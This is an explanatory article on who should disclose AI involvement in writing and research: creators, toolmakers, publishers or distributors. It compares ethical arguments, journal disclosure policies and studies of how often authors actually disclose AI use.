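# Who should be responsible for disclosing AI involvement in creative and professional work

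## What does it mean to disclose AI involvement, and who could do it?

AI disclosure is a statement that an artificial intelligence system helped make a piece of work, such as a news story, novel, song, research paper or legal brief. The system is usually generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Some disclosures are one line under a picture, while others are a paragraph naming each tool, its version and the task it did. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, journals, newsrooms, courts, online shops and governments have written disclosure rules, which differ on who has to make the statement.

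In an invented example, a freelance writer is preparing a magazine feature on a city's plan to bring back its trams. She asks a chatbot for background and gets a summary of the debate with a list of studies, some of which she reads. When she gets stuck on the history of the old tram network, she has the chatbot draft two paragraphs, changes some of the wording and keeps the rest. Before filing, she runs a grammar tool over the whole text and accepts most of its suggestions. The magazine's editor cuts and checks the piece, and the art desk makes an illustration with an image generator. After publication, a news app picks up the article and puts a three-sentence summary from its own AI system above the link. In total, the writer, the magazine and the news app have used AI at five points.

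### Who knows what

Four kinds of party could disclose AI involvement to that commuter. The freelancer is the creator, who makes the work and signs it. The companies that supply the chatbot, the grammar tool and the image generator are toolmakers. The magazine is the publisher, which selects and edits work and takes responsibility for it, and the news app is a distributor, which carries work it did not select or edit. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a voluntary framework from a coalition of companies, media organisations, academics and civil society groups, uses nearly the same categories. It puts publishers and distributors in one group, then separates "active" channels, which make editorial decisions, from "passive" ones, which mostly host other people's material. The framework was designed for realistic images, audio and video, but suggests it might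 also guide the handling of text.

| Party | In the example | What it knows about the AI use | What it can show the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Freelancer | Which tasks she gave the chatbot, and roughly what she kept | A note with the article, if the magazine prints it |
| Toolmaker | Chatbot, grammar and image companies | What their own systems produced, but not what became of it | Little directly; a mark inside the file |
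| Publisher | Magazine | Its own illustration; for the text, what the freelancer reports | A credit line, an editor's note, a published policy |
| Distributor | News app | Its own summary; for the rest, what arrives with the article | A label beside the headline or the summary |

The freelancer knows the most, but even she may not know everything. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of journal editors at which an audience member told of consulting many AI models over about a hundred exchanges while formulating a statistical model. The researcher could no longer reconstruct every model or prompt. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, advised reporting that broad pattern rather than trying to reconstruct every exchange. Mark Glickman, who chaired the session, observed that after enough back-and-forth even an honest author may struggle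 to tell their own reasoning from the machine's help. The freelancer can certainly say that a chatbot drafted the tram history, but she may not be able to say whether the angle of the whole feature was hers or came from the summary she read on the first morning. She may also have used AI without choosing to. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) points out that AI is now built into search engines and word processors.

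The chatbot company, by contrast, handled every request on its servers but cannot tell whether the freelancer published the two paragraphs, rewrote them or threw them away. Partnership on AI accordingly asks toolmakers to give creators and distributors ways to disclose AI involvement and to build hidden signals into what their systems produce, but does not ask them to vouch for the finished work.

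The magazine's own staff made the illustration, so it can learn from them whether AI was used, but for the text it depends on what the freelancer chooses to mention. Some rules for scholarly publishing also cover publishers' own use of AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of its recommendations, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) asks editors and publishers, as well as authors and peer reviewers, to state which tool they used and for what purpose.

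The news app's summary has real counterparts. Sharma (2026), in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*, reported that Google has been testing a button in Discover, its feed of recommended stories, that opens an AI-generated overview of the topic instead of the publisher's page. In late 2024, one of Apple's AI summaries of news notifications attributed a false report to the BBC. The summaries now carry a large red warning, according to Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*. In cases like these, the writer and the publisher may discover the AI text only when they see it on their own phones, and only the distributor can label it.

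So the four roles depend more on the contribution than on the company. The magazine publishes the freelancer's prose but is much closer to being the creator of the picture. The app distributes the article and creates the summary. Partnership on AI allows for this overlap and gives social media platforms as its example of an organisation that fits several categories.

### Telling an editor, telling a reader, telling a machine

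Suppose the freelancer mentions the chatbot in the email she sends with her article. This is gatekeeper disclosure, a statement to someone who decides whether the work goes any further, such as an editor, a court, a client or a shop. The commuter never sees the email. If the magazine prints a line about the two paragraphs at the foot of the page, that is audience disclosure. Gatekeeper disclosure does not automatically lead to audience disclosure, since the editor may judge the matter too small to print, or forget.

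Scientific journals commonly want disclosure to both editors and readers. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* calls for authors to describe their use of AI to the editor in the cover letter and to readers in the appropriate section of the submitted work. An earlier edition of *AI Best Practices for Authors*, from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, gave book authors separate advice on telling publishers, readers and Amazon. Amazon's self-publishing service required authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but at that time it did not pass this information on to buyers.

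Disclosures also differ in form. "Illustration made with AI", printed under the tram picture, is a visible label. The image file may also hold a machine-readable mark, which software can read but people usually cannot see. This mark may be a provenance record, which is signed data attached to the file listing how it was made and changed, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the image itself. Partnership on AI calls disclosure that viewers or listeners can perceive "direct" and disclosure that sits inside the file "indirect". An indirect disclosure informs the commuter only if the app reads it and displays something. El Ali, Venkatraj and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* and found it unclear how provenance data should appear to users.

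An AI detector is different because it estimates from the finished work alone whether AI made it. If the app ran the freelancer's article through a detector and labelled it based on the score, the app would be publishing a guess about how the freelancer wrote it. Partnership on AI asks distributors to disclose synthetic material that they "confidently detect", but AI-written prose is hard to detect with confidence.

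### Disclosing the use and answering for the result

If one of the two drafted paragraphs contained a 1938 passenger figure that the chatbot had made up, a note reading "AI helped to draft this article" would not correct the figure or show whether the freelancer had checked it. She could also have confirmed every number in the city archive without disclosing that she had used AI.

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, distinguishes disclosing that someone used a model from what he calls authorial warrant, a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims in their part of the work. Warrant depends on whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification, and even a full account of the safeguards does not establish it. Minge Xie, an editor who spoke on the panel that Yan and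 colleagues describe, recalled a submission whose authors had openly reported an AI-generated study design and simulation. The submission looked complete but lacked depth.

Some editors conclude that they should focus on answerability and stop investigating who or what composed a text. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026), drawing on a quarter of a century as an editor of the journal *Bioethics*, argues that nobody can verify who wrote the sentences and that a journal needs a guarantor: an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. In his view, a person becomes accountable by submitting the work. Schuklenk had earlier signed *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023), which advised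 authors, "when in doubt, disclose". The two positions are compatible, because an author may owe a disclosure that no editor can check. His argument shows that a journal can hold someone to account without knowing how the text was produced, but it leaves open whether readers have their own interest in knowing. Resnik and colleagues separate the duties, holding that scientists who use AI agents must oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer for the research after publication.

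Answerability is also why nearly all scholarly publishers refuse to list AI as an author. Several papers named ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release, and publishers moved quickly to stop the practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals on conduct, reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for submitted work. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, because it has no legal standing. If the data turn out to be wrong, someone has to explain the error, correct it and, if necessary, take the blame, and a chatbot cannot be held accountable for any of this. The human authors are therefore responsible for the whole paper, including the parts the tool produced.

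The main objection is that many human authors also fail the responsibility test. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, observes that in large medical collaborations a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and often no single person can vouch for the whole paper. Journals could drop the responsibility requirement, which might let AI in, enforce it strictly, which would exclude a great many people, or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Levy considers the third option the least disruptive, and it still excludes AI, which cannot answer even for its own part. Mirończuk builds on the same option. Journals can therefore still exclude AI from authorship, but under a narrower requirement than the one they usually state.

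Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) was an exception to the usual ban on AI authors. It required an AI system as primary author, and its organisers argued that the ban encourages researchers to hide or play down what AI did. The earlier Authors Guild guide also included naming the AI as an "author" among the ways to inform readers. Where the ban applies, AI involvement has to be disclosed somewhere other than the byline.

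### Who speaks, to whom, and about how much

El Ali and colleagues asked 16 researchers, designers and engineers to analyze a draft European disclosure rule by asking who, what, when, where, why and how. The group produced 149 questions. Existing rules differ mainly on three: who discloses, to whom, and how much AI involvement the disclosure covers.

A rule can require each party to disclose the AI use it added itself. The freelancer would then disclose AI use in the text, the magazine in the picture and the app in the summary, and the commuter would have to piece the three disclosures together. Alternatively, a rule can make one party responsible for disclosing everything. The app is the obvious candidate because it is closest to the reader, but it can report only what the others have passed on, so its label will be wrong if either the freelancer or the magazine leaves out its AI use.

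The content of a disclosure also depends on who should receive it. On the editors' panel, Yulin Hswen of the medical journal *JAMA* wanted the tool, version, prompts and dates, because other scientists need them to evaluate and reproduce a study. Xie thought editors needed an account of the process rather than a collection of prompts. A commuter reading about trams doesn't need a version number, but she might well care that the picture was AI-generated.

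Rules differ most on how much AI use must be disclosed. *AI Best Practices*, the American Academy of Family Physicians' (AAFP) guidance for authors, requires a separate disclosure for each tool but exempts grammar and spelling checkers and the AI overviews in search engines. John Benjamins, an academic publisher, also exempts spelling and grammar correction. The earlier Authors Guild guide exempted brainstorming and copyediting and asked for disclosure once a manuscript included an "appreciable" amount of AI-generated text. It gave no number, so it is unclear whether two paragraphs in a long feature would count. Resnik and colleagues would require disclosure only of substantial and deliberate uses, whereas Albert favoured disclosure at every level, including writing assistance. The freelancer would have to disclose her grammar tool only under Albert's approach, unless it had rewritten her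 sentences so heavily that it no longer counted as a grammar tool.

According to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), many writers do not know when others expect a disclosure, what it should look like or how to make one. Readers also learn little from vague disclosures. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) gives the example "AI was used for manuscript preparation", which could mean that an author used AI to correct some commas or took the paper's central idea from a chatbot.

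The amount of AI involvement may also be the wrong measure. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting and language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for deciding which claims, sources or interpretations count. If the freelancer treated the chatbot's list of studies as a starting point, judged each study herself and looked for others, her delegation was routine. If she relied on the list to decide which side of the tram debate the evidence supported, the chatbot's research shaped the article more than the two paragraphs it drafted, even though that research added no sentences to the text.

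## Why would anyone owe a disclosure?

Suppose the freelancer's tram feature is accurate, her editor likes it, and she never mentions the chatbot. It isn't obvious that she has wronged anyone. There are four main arguments that she has, with a different victim in each.

### Credit, reliability, deception and the buyer's wishes

The credit argument is that signing a work claims credit for making it, and nobody should accept credit for work they did not do, so a creator who leaves a substantial part of a work to AI should say so. If she doesn't, she wrongs the people who compete with her for commissions, jobs and prizes. In *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) regard unearned academic credit as wrong in itself, because it is deceptive and unjust, and also as harmful, because people are discouraged when colleagues win promotion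 for papers they barely worked on. They add that AI has removed an obstacle to taking such credit. Before about 2023, a researcher who wanted to sign a paper without earning it had to contend or collude with whoever had written it, but a paper written by a chatbot has no other author who could object.

The reliability argument is that people who use a work need to know what might have gone wrong with it. AI can invent references and produce fluent but unfounded text, and readers may not be able to tell from the finished page. So whoever offers the work for others to rely on should tell them where AI was used. Resnik and colleagues add that a disclosure gives investigators a record if a problem emerges later. One objection is that authors are already responsible for everything they sign, so readers need no warning. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of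 science?* rejects this objection because no author can fully verify where a model's text came from, since the link between its training data and its output is opaque.

Staying silent about AI use can also deceive readers. If the commuter assumes a person wrote the feature, and the freelancer and the magazine know this, they are letting her keep a false belief that they encouraged. If the belief matters to her, they should correct it. This argument weakens as readers stop making that assumption. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, expects most writing to involve some AI eventually, and remarks that a 1990s paper with a spellcheck disclosure would look silly now. Once the commuter expects AI in every feature, silence no longer misleads her, though she may still want to know which paragraphs to distrust.

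Finally, buyers may care how a thing was made even if they cannot detect the difference, as people do with eggs and rugs. A seller who knows this and keeps quiet takes money on terms the buyer would have refused. *Why AI transparency is not enough*, a post on the academic blog Leiden Madtrics, lists data theft, exploited labour and water consumption among the harms of generative AI, and a reader who objects to those will object however good the novel is. But some buyers might object to a grammar tool too, and sellers cannot anticipate every objection, so the argument is plausible only for preferences that the seller knows to be common.

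| Argument | Whom it binds | Grammar help | Drafting | Full generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whoever signs the work | No | If substantial | Yes |
| Reliability | Whoever offers the work for others to rely on | Only if an edit could change the meaning | Yes, in factual work | Yes, in factual work |
| Deception | Whoever presents the work to people who assume a human made it | No | Depends on what they assume | Yes, while they assume it |
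| Buyers' wishes | Whoever sells the work | Only if many buyers object | If many buyers object | Usually |

The arguments can conflict. Turner cites a study in which readers rated creative writing less favourably when they believed AI had helped with it. That is evidence that book buyers care about AI involvement, and so a reason to tell them, but it is also a reason to worry that disclosure in peer review will bias the referee.

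### The case against disclosing writing help

The case for disclosing grammar help is weakest under all four arguments, yet some journals have required authors to disclose any AI assistance with writing. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) argues that journals should drop this requirement. It defines writing assistance as using AI to improve the grammar, style and readability of existing text, and holds that none of the three standard arguments it considers justifies mandatory disclosure of such use. Its four authors had supported mandatory disclosure in earlier publications, including the 2023 editors' statement, whose lead author, Gregory Kaebnick, is one of them.

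Hosseini and colleagues reply to the credit argument that AI is merging into word processors, so authors will soon be unable to separate its contribution from their own. They also expect that AI will come to deserve too little credit to need acknowledgement. Researchers who collect samples by mail need the post office, but they don't thank it in their papers. Hosseini and colleagues give a practical answer to the objection that AI helps far more than a dictionary does, which is that journals cannot enforce a mandate because they cannot reliably detect AI text.

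Earp and colleagues answer the reliability argument by saying that a disclosure helps readers only if it identifies the tool, the prompt and the affected passages. Few authors will do this for every sentence, and most will settle for one vague line. They take an example from an earlier paper by Kendall about an academic who published articles on seemingly unrelated subjects, each with a note that ChatGPT had partially generated the text and that he had edited it. Readers could not tell whether ChatGPT had written 1% of an article or all of it.

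The remaining argument is that disclosure helps editors apply their own rules. This makes sense for a journal such as *Science*, which at the time refused AI-generated images. But Hosseini and colleagues knew of no journal that banned writing assistance, so editors would have no such ban to enforce. Disclosure could also suggest to a referee that the author's first language is not English, and invite prejudice. The paper therefore proposes optional checkboxes at submission, which become visible only after publication.

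The objection about vague statements is convincing for grammar help. The objection about enforcement is too broad, because it would also apply to wholly generated papers. Journals cannot reliably detect those either, but hardly anyone concludes that their authors may keep quiet. Earp and colleagues compare disclosure to conflict-of-interest rules, which cannot make dishonesty impossible but do create a public record and a professional expectation. They want every manuscript to declare no AI use, AI copyediting of text that a human drafted, or substantive use. If everyone has to make a declaration, choosing the middle option should attract less attention.

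### Where revising ends and generating begins

The whole voluntary proposal depends on distinguishing between revising existing text and generating new text. Hosseini and colleagues admit that the two can overlap but maintain that people can still tell them apart, because AI produces what users request, whether that is better grammar or new sentences.

One of the paper's peer reviewers raised a difficult case. An author asks AI to improve and shorten "we didn't find any difference between male and female participants" and gets back "no difference was found across genders". The author asked for a revision, but the AI replaced sex with gender, which is a different variable. Hosseini and colleagues respond that authors must check the output. This is sound advice, but in giving it they concede that the wording of a request does not determine whether the tool will change the meaning.

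The rule could also require disclosure from people it was meant to protect. Suppose a researcher with limited English types rough notes containing every claim she wants to make and asks an AI for a fluent paragraph. Although the ideas are all hers, the sentences are all new, so on a strict reading this is generation and she would have to disclose it. The paper's suggested checkboxes make the distinction between assistance and generation even less clear, because they list summarising content and finding examples as writing assistance, alongside grammar checks. Summarising and finding examples can both add new material to a paper.

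Turner describes a slope that runs from fixing a typo through shortening a sentence, tightening an argument and suggesting one, to generating a whole discussion section. Journals have not agreed where on this slope to start requiring disclosure. Matsubara (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many require it when AI is used to "revise, or edit" but not when it checks grammar, and that the criteria remain unclear. The distinction between revising and generating works at the two ends of Turner's slope but gives authors little guidance in the middle, where much everyday use falls.

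### Intentional and substantial use

A different test comes from Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*. They would make disclosure mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone employs the tool directly, with a specific purpose in mind. It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on a study's conclusions, or when it directly affects the content of the research or publication. Resnik and Hosseini offer three criteria for substantial use, any one of which is enough:

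- using AI to make decisions that directly affect the results
- using AI to generate content, data or images
- using AI to analyse content, data or images

In Mirończuk's summary of the scheme, disclosure below this level is optional for editing, finding references, brainstorming and feedback on existing ideas, and unnecessary for incidental uses such as phrase suggestions.

Resnik and Hosseini wrote for researchers, but their test can also be applied to the freelancer. Her two drafted paragraphs are generated content, so she would have to disclose them. Her grammar tool falls in the optional tier. The chatbot's list of studies is harder to classify, because finding references is optional, but relying on the list to reach her conclusion would make the use substantial. Brainstorming raises the same problem. A writer could have to disclose two routine paragraphs of history but not a central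 idea that came from a chatbot, even though the idea is what earns her the credit. Sorting uses by task is convenient, but a task's category does not always match its effect, which is what the definition of "substantial" depends on.

Intention also matters to whether she deceived anyone, but it matters much less to the argument about reliability, because an unrequested AI summary above her search results can mislead her as badly as one she asked for.

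### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 Harlan Krumholz, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), published an editorial explaining why his journal does not require authors to disclose AI that they use solely as a writing tool. Authors must still report AI used to conduct research, because it is part of their method. Cademartiri (2026), in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, supports the policy. Like Schuklenk, he cares more about whether the authors answer for the paper than about who or what wrote its sentences. A fabricated reference is just as false whether it came from AI or an exhausted junior doctor. Cademartiri, who works in Italy, also questions whether it is fair to make people label help with their English when native speakers have the same advantage naturally.

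Turner agrees with Krumholz, which is a little awkward because he requires disclosures from his own students. They write to develop skills, and he wants to know which ones they practised. After reading many of these statements, he doubts he can tell from even an accurate one whether a student learned anything. His main complaint about journal mandates is that honest authors have to explain themselves while dishonest ones leave the disclosure box empty.

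Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, reaches the opposite conclusion about mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures urgently. He served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to spot. One of the others won positive scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether generated papers could get past human referees and intended to train their system on the referees' comments.

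These cases do not clearly favour disclosure over responsibility. Authors who never read their own paper would also violate JACC's policy. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but Kretschmer reports that authors who broke it rarely faced discipline and that few well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. His evidence better shows why referees want the information. SODA guarantees only that the first ten pages will be read, so referees would know where to look if authors disclosed that AI had produced the later proofs.

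JACC's policy is also hard to apply to mathematics because the two fields differ in how the writing relates to the research. A cardiologist runs a trial and then writes it up, so an editor can separate the research from the prose. In a mathematics paper the written proof is the result, and much of philosophy works the same way. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, observes that mathematicians have traditionally not reported their methods because everyone worked the same way, by reading, walking and discussing at a whiteboard. Now that methods differ, she wants a methods section that could easily fill a page. She thinks a note that a model proved three lemmas distributes credit without describing how anyone got the proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes authors as people who both take credit for results and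 answer for their correctness. It also asks mathematicians to disclose AI use in research, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

The publisher JMIR also defends disclosure in medicine. *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026) compares it to a funding or conflict-of-interest statement. If authors specify what the AI did and who verified the results, reviewers can spend their limited time on the parts that need it. Leiden Madtrics rejects the comparison with conflicts of interest. It argues that handing a task to AI is a choice of method, and that researchers should have to justify that choice, including their trust in a closed commercial system, rather than just declare it.

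Mirończuk's paper on authorial warrant (October 2026) gives some support to each side. He accepts that disclosure can be useful documentation, but thinks a thesis defence or a response to reviewers is a better test of an author's grasp of a claim. If a journal wants a declaration about responsibility, he suggests that authors confirm they followed sound practices, though he concedes that a dishonest author could sign that too. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes a compromise: authors would tell editors about every use of AI, and readers only about uses that could influence the science. In a 2026 consultation document, the International Science Council still lists as open questions which uses authors should disclose and whether disclosure should be mandatory.

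### Ghostwriters, editors and research assistants

People have long signed words that someone else wrote. Ministers read out their speechwriters' texts, and footballers publish memoirs written by journalists. Few people feel cheated, because the custom is well known and the ghostwriter agreed to it for a fee. In academic publishing, the same arrangement is called ghost authorship and counts as an abuse. The credit and deception arguments explain the difference, since a university may hire a researcher because of her papers, while readers don't generally admire a footballer for his prose. So the ghostwriting comparison excuses undisclosed AI use only where the audience knows the custom and the person signing doesn't claim the skill involved.

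Most AI use is closer to the work of an editor or assistant. The magazine's editor changes the freelancer's sentences without telling readers. Earp and colleagues point out that journals do not ask co-authors for minutes of their meetings or drafts showing who wrote which paragraph. They see no reason to demand the equivalent from people who use AI. Their test for authorship is whether the person's originality, skill and effort would have counted as substantial in a comparable collaboration between humans.

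For disclosure, we can similarly ask whether a human who did the same job would have deserved a mention. A copyeditor who fixed the freelancer's grammar would not expect one. If another writer had supplied two paragraphs, the magazine would at least want to know. An assistant who compiled the list of studies might get a line of thanks in a book, though probably not in a magazine.

The comparison does not hold for responsibility. A human assistant can share the blame for a wrong number, but when a chatbot invents the 1938 passenger figure, the freelancer takes all the blame. She still deserves little credit for the paragraph around it, so accepting full responsibility for a text does not earn full credit for it. JACC's policy answers the reliability argument well, at least if authors really check everything, but it largely does not address the credit argument.

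Earp and colleagues also describe a "provenance problem", in which a model introduces someone else's idea into a manuscript and the author mistakes it for her own. Human assistants plagiarise too, but an author can question them about it. The public seems to distinguish between help from AI and help from people. In an experiment by Niszczota and Conway that Mirończuk describes, 402 people in the United States judged it less morally acceptable to delegate parts of research to a language model than to a PhD student, and they expected the model's work to be less accurate. Participants were not told whether anyone had checked the output, so the experiment measures their expectations of AI, not the quality of the research.

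For literature, the philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a more generous view of credit, which he calls "distant writing". The human specifies what the text should be, selects from what the model produces and takes responsibility for the finished work. Mirończuk thinks this is too little for research, where an author must also be able to defend the claims. A novelist who worked this way could honestly claim to have designed her book, but she would still owe readers a disclosure if they would take her name on the cover to mean she had written the sentences herself.

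### Duties without a byline

Neither the chatbot company nor the news app signs the tram feature, so neither owes a disclosure under the credit argument. Under the reliability argument, the chatbot company must be candid about how often its system makes mistakes, but that duty does not extend to the tram feature. The app has a fuller duty for the summary it wrote, because commuters may rely on it without opening the article.

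The deception argument applies less strongly to both companies. A toolmaker tells the commuter nothing, but it knows that some customers will pass off its output as their own. That gives it a reason to make disclosure possible, for instance by marking files, but not obviously a reason to make every disclosure itself. A distributor that repeats a false byline deceives people only if it knows the byline is false or could easily have found out. The argument from buyers' wishes is more demanding. A shop takes the money and designs the product page, so it can hardly say that telling buyers what they want to know is someone else's responsibility.

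Giving the duty to whichever party can disclose most cheaply might seem simplest. Legal theorists have made a similar argument about accidents, placing the cost on whoever could have prevented them at the least expense. Toolmakers look like the obvious choice, since once a company has built a marking system, it can mark every output at very little cost.

But the mark that the company can easily add can show only that a system produced an image or a passage, not whether the freelancer took her whole angle from the chatbot. To find that out, the company would have to search her conversations and compare them with the published article. Earp and colleagues warn that researchers who expect others to read their prompts may avoid basic questions and unpopular ideas. They cite a study of people who share AI accounts, which surveyed 245 users and interviewed 36. Some participants reported rephrasing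 their questions, avoiding personal topics or deleting their chat histories. The freelancer could say in one sentence whether her angle came from the chatbot. The main drawback for her is the risk to her reputation, but if that risk excused people from disclosing, those with the most to hide would have the strongest excuse.

The burden of disclosing can help decide who should do it, but only once someone is owed the information. This consideration suits the reliability argument and the argument from buyers' wishes, because the commuter needs the facts and has little reason to care who supplies them. The freelancer's duty to be honest about credit, however, can't be passed to someone else. If the app accurately labeled the AI use in the feature, the commuter would no longer be misled, but the freelancer would still be claiming credit for two paragraphs she did not write.

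## Do researchers disclose when journals require it?

Scholarly journals make authors responsible for disclosing AI use, and studies of these journals provide the best measurements of whether creators comply. Journals ask thousands of authors the same question about whether they used AI and keep the answers, and anyone can search the published papers for signs of AI.

### What the rules require

Medical journals largely follow ICMJE, which asks authors to disclose AI use to both the editor and the reader. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations, stating that every journal should have an AI policy and tell its authors about it. COPE's *Generative AI Policy*, which journals in many fields copy into their own instructions, directs authors to name the tool in the Materials and Methods section, or its equivalent, and explain how they used it.

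The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a dozen other medical journals, revised its rules in August 2026. The rules are now among the most detailed and set different requirements for different tasks. The table follows the summary in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

| Task | May authors use AI? | Where they disclose it |
|---|---|---|
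| Checking grammar and spelling | Yes | Nowhere |
| Preparing the manuscript, searching the literature, translating | Yes | Acknowledgments |
| Conducting the research | Yes | Methods |
| Making charts of the results | Yes | Figure legend |
| Creating or altering clinical images, video or audio | Only as part of the research method | Methods |
| Generating or formatting references | No | |
| Drafting opinion pieces, letters and online comments | No | |
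| Answering reviewers and editors | No | |

An entry in the acknowledgments must state the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and how and where the authors used it. The authors must also confirm that they take responsibility for the result. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the network's position that this responsibility covers all content, including text that humans wrote without AI. The bans are a response to a rise in invented references and a surge of letters and opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic.

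Oxford University Press (OUP) followed in September. Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, announced guidelines for books and journal articles under which OUP expects authors to be open about any "significant" use of AI. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) wants abstracts submitted to its meetings to end with a sentence disclosing this whenever AI produced new text or other material.

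A researcher who asks a chatbot to smooth out a clumsy paragraph has to decide whether that counts as a grammar check under JAMA's policy, new text under AACR's or a significant use under OUP's. The International Science Council is consulting on a shared standard, but until one exists, the answer may vary from journal to journal.

### Five million papers and 76 disclosures

The largest test of these rules is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. He and Bu classified 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of a standard ranking, by their AI policies as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy they could find, 27 banned AI writing and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, almost 800 more required disclosure.

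They then estimated how much AI text was in the 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their main method relies on the fact that chatbots use some adjectives, such as "pivotal", much more often than people do. In a batch of abstracts where a share α comes from AI, the expected frequency of any adjective is (1 − α) times its frequency in human writing plus α times its frequency in AI writing. The method finds the value of α that makes the adjectives in the batch most probable. It gives an estimate for the whole batch and cannot identify which abstracts are AI-written.

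The estimated share rose steeply from 2023, at similar rates in journals with and without policies. Average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 at journals with policies and 0.059 at those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). Two other methods based on word frequencies gave almost the same trend, while the results of a commercial detector run on a small sample matched it less closely.

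The result is striking, but it concerns whether the policies reduce AI use, which most of them were not meant to do. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% let authors use AI for writing and editing, so an author who uses a chatbot and says so has complied but still adds to α. The comparison is also rather rough, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. Some papers in the "policy" group must have appeared before the policy did. And since the test compares at most 53 monthly figures on each side, it could easily miss a modest effect.

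He and Bu also examined a smaller set of papers whose full text they could download. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, they found 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed AI help with the writing.

The 75,172 papers include all those whose authors never used AI, as well as papers in journals that had no rule, so that number is not the share of authors who obeyed the rules. He and Bu searched only published text, so they could not see anything that authors told editors in a cover letter or submission form. Their method also can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so an author who used AI only to correct her grammar may have raised α without being required to disclose it.

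It is better to compare disclosures with estimated use. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of the full texts contained a disclosure, and He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI. This ratio is uncertain because the full-text sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most 19 disclosures. Still, the true ratio would have to be much lower for compliance to be good.

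Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had such a policy, so there is no sign here that authors disclosed more because a journal instructed them to. Seventy-six papers are too few to settle the question, and journals differ in how much they publish.

### What happens when a journal asks

Instructions to authors are long, and many people do not read them closely. Some publishers instead ask about AI in the submission form, where every author has to answer. An author who wants to hide AI use then has to give a false answer rather than just leave it out.

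BMJ Group made its question about AI use mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers the answers given at 49 of its journals up to November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions, or 5.7%. Of those who disclosed, 87% had used it to improve their writing, 7.5% to translate and 6.1% to generate data or other output.

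Since August 2023, the JAMA Network has asked authors to disclose AI use. They did so in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 journals through October 2025, according to a MedPage Today report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). An earlier count by the same group, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found disclosures in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts, with the monthly rate rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Subtracting the earlier count from the later one gives a rate of a little over 5% for the summer and early autumn of 2025.

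These rates are many times higher than 0.1%, which suggests that asking authors about AI use increases disclosure. But the comparison is loose because the BMJ and JAMA figures cover only medicine, include papers that the journals later rejected, and count all disclosures to editors, including any that readers never saw.

These disclosure rates are still low compared with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers say they use AI in their work, and AlFayyad and colleagues suspect underreporting. But a researcher who used a chatbot to find references for an earlier paper can truthfully say in a survey that she uses AI and tell a journal that she did not use it for her current one. Showing that authors are giving journals false answers requires evidence about AI use in the same manuscripts.

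### The gap at the cancer journals

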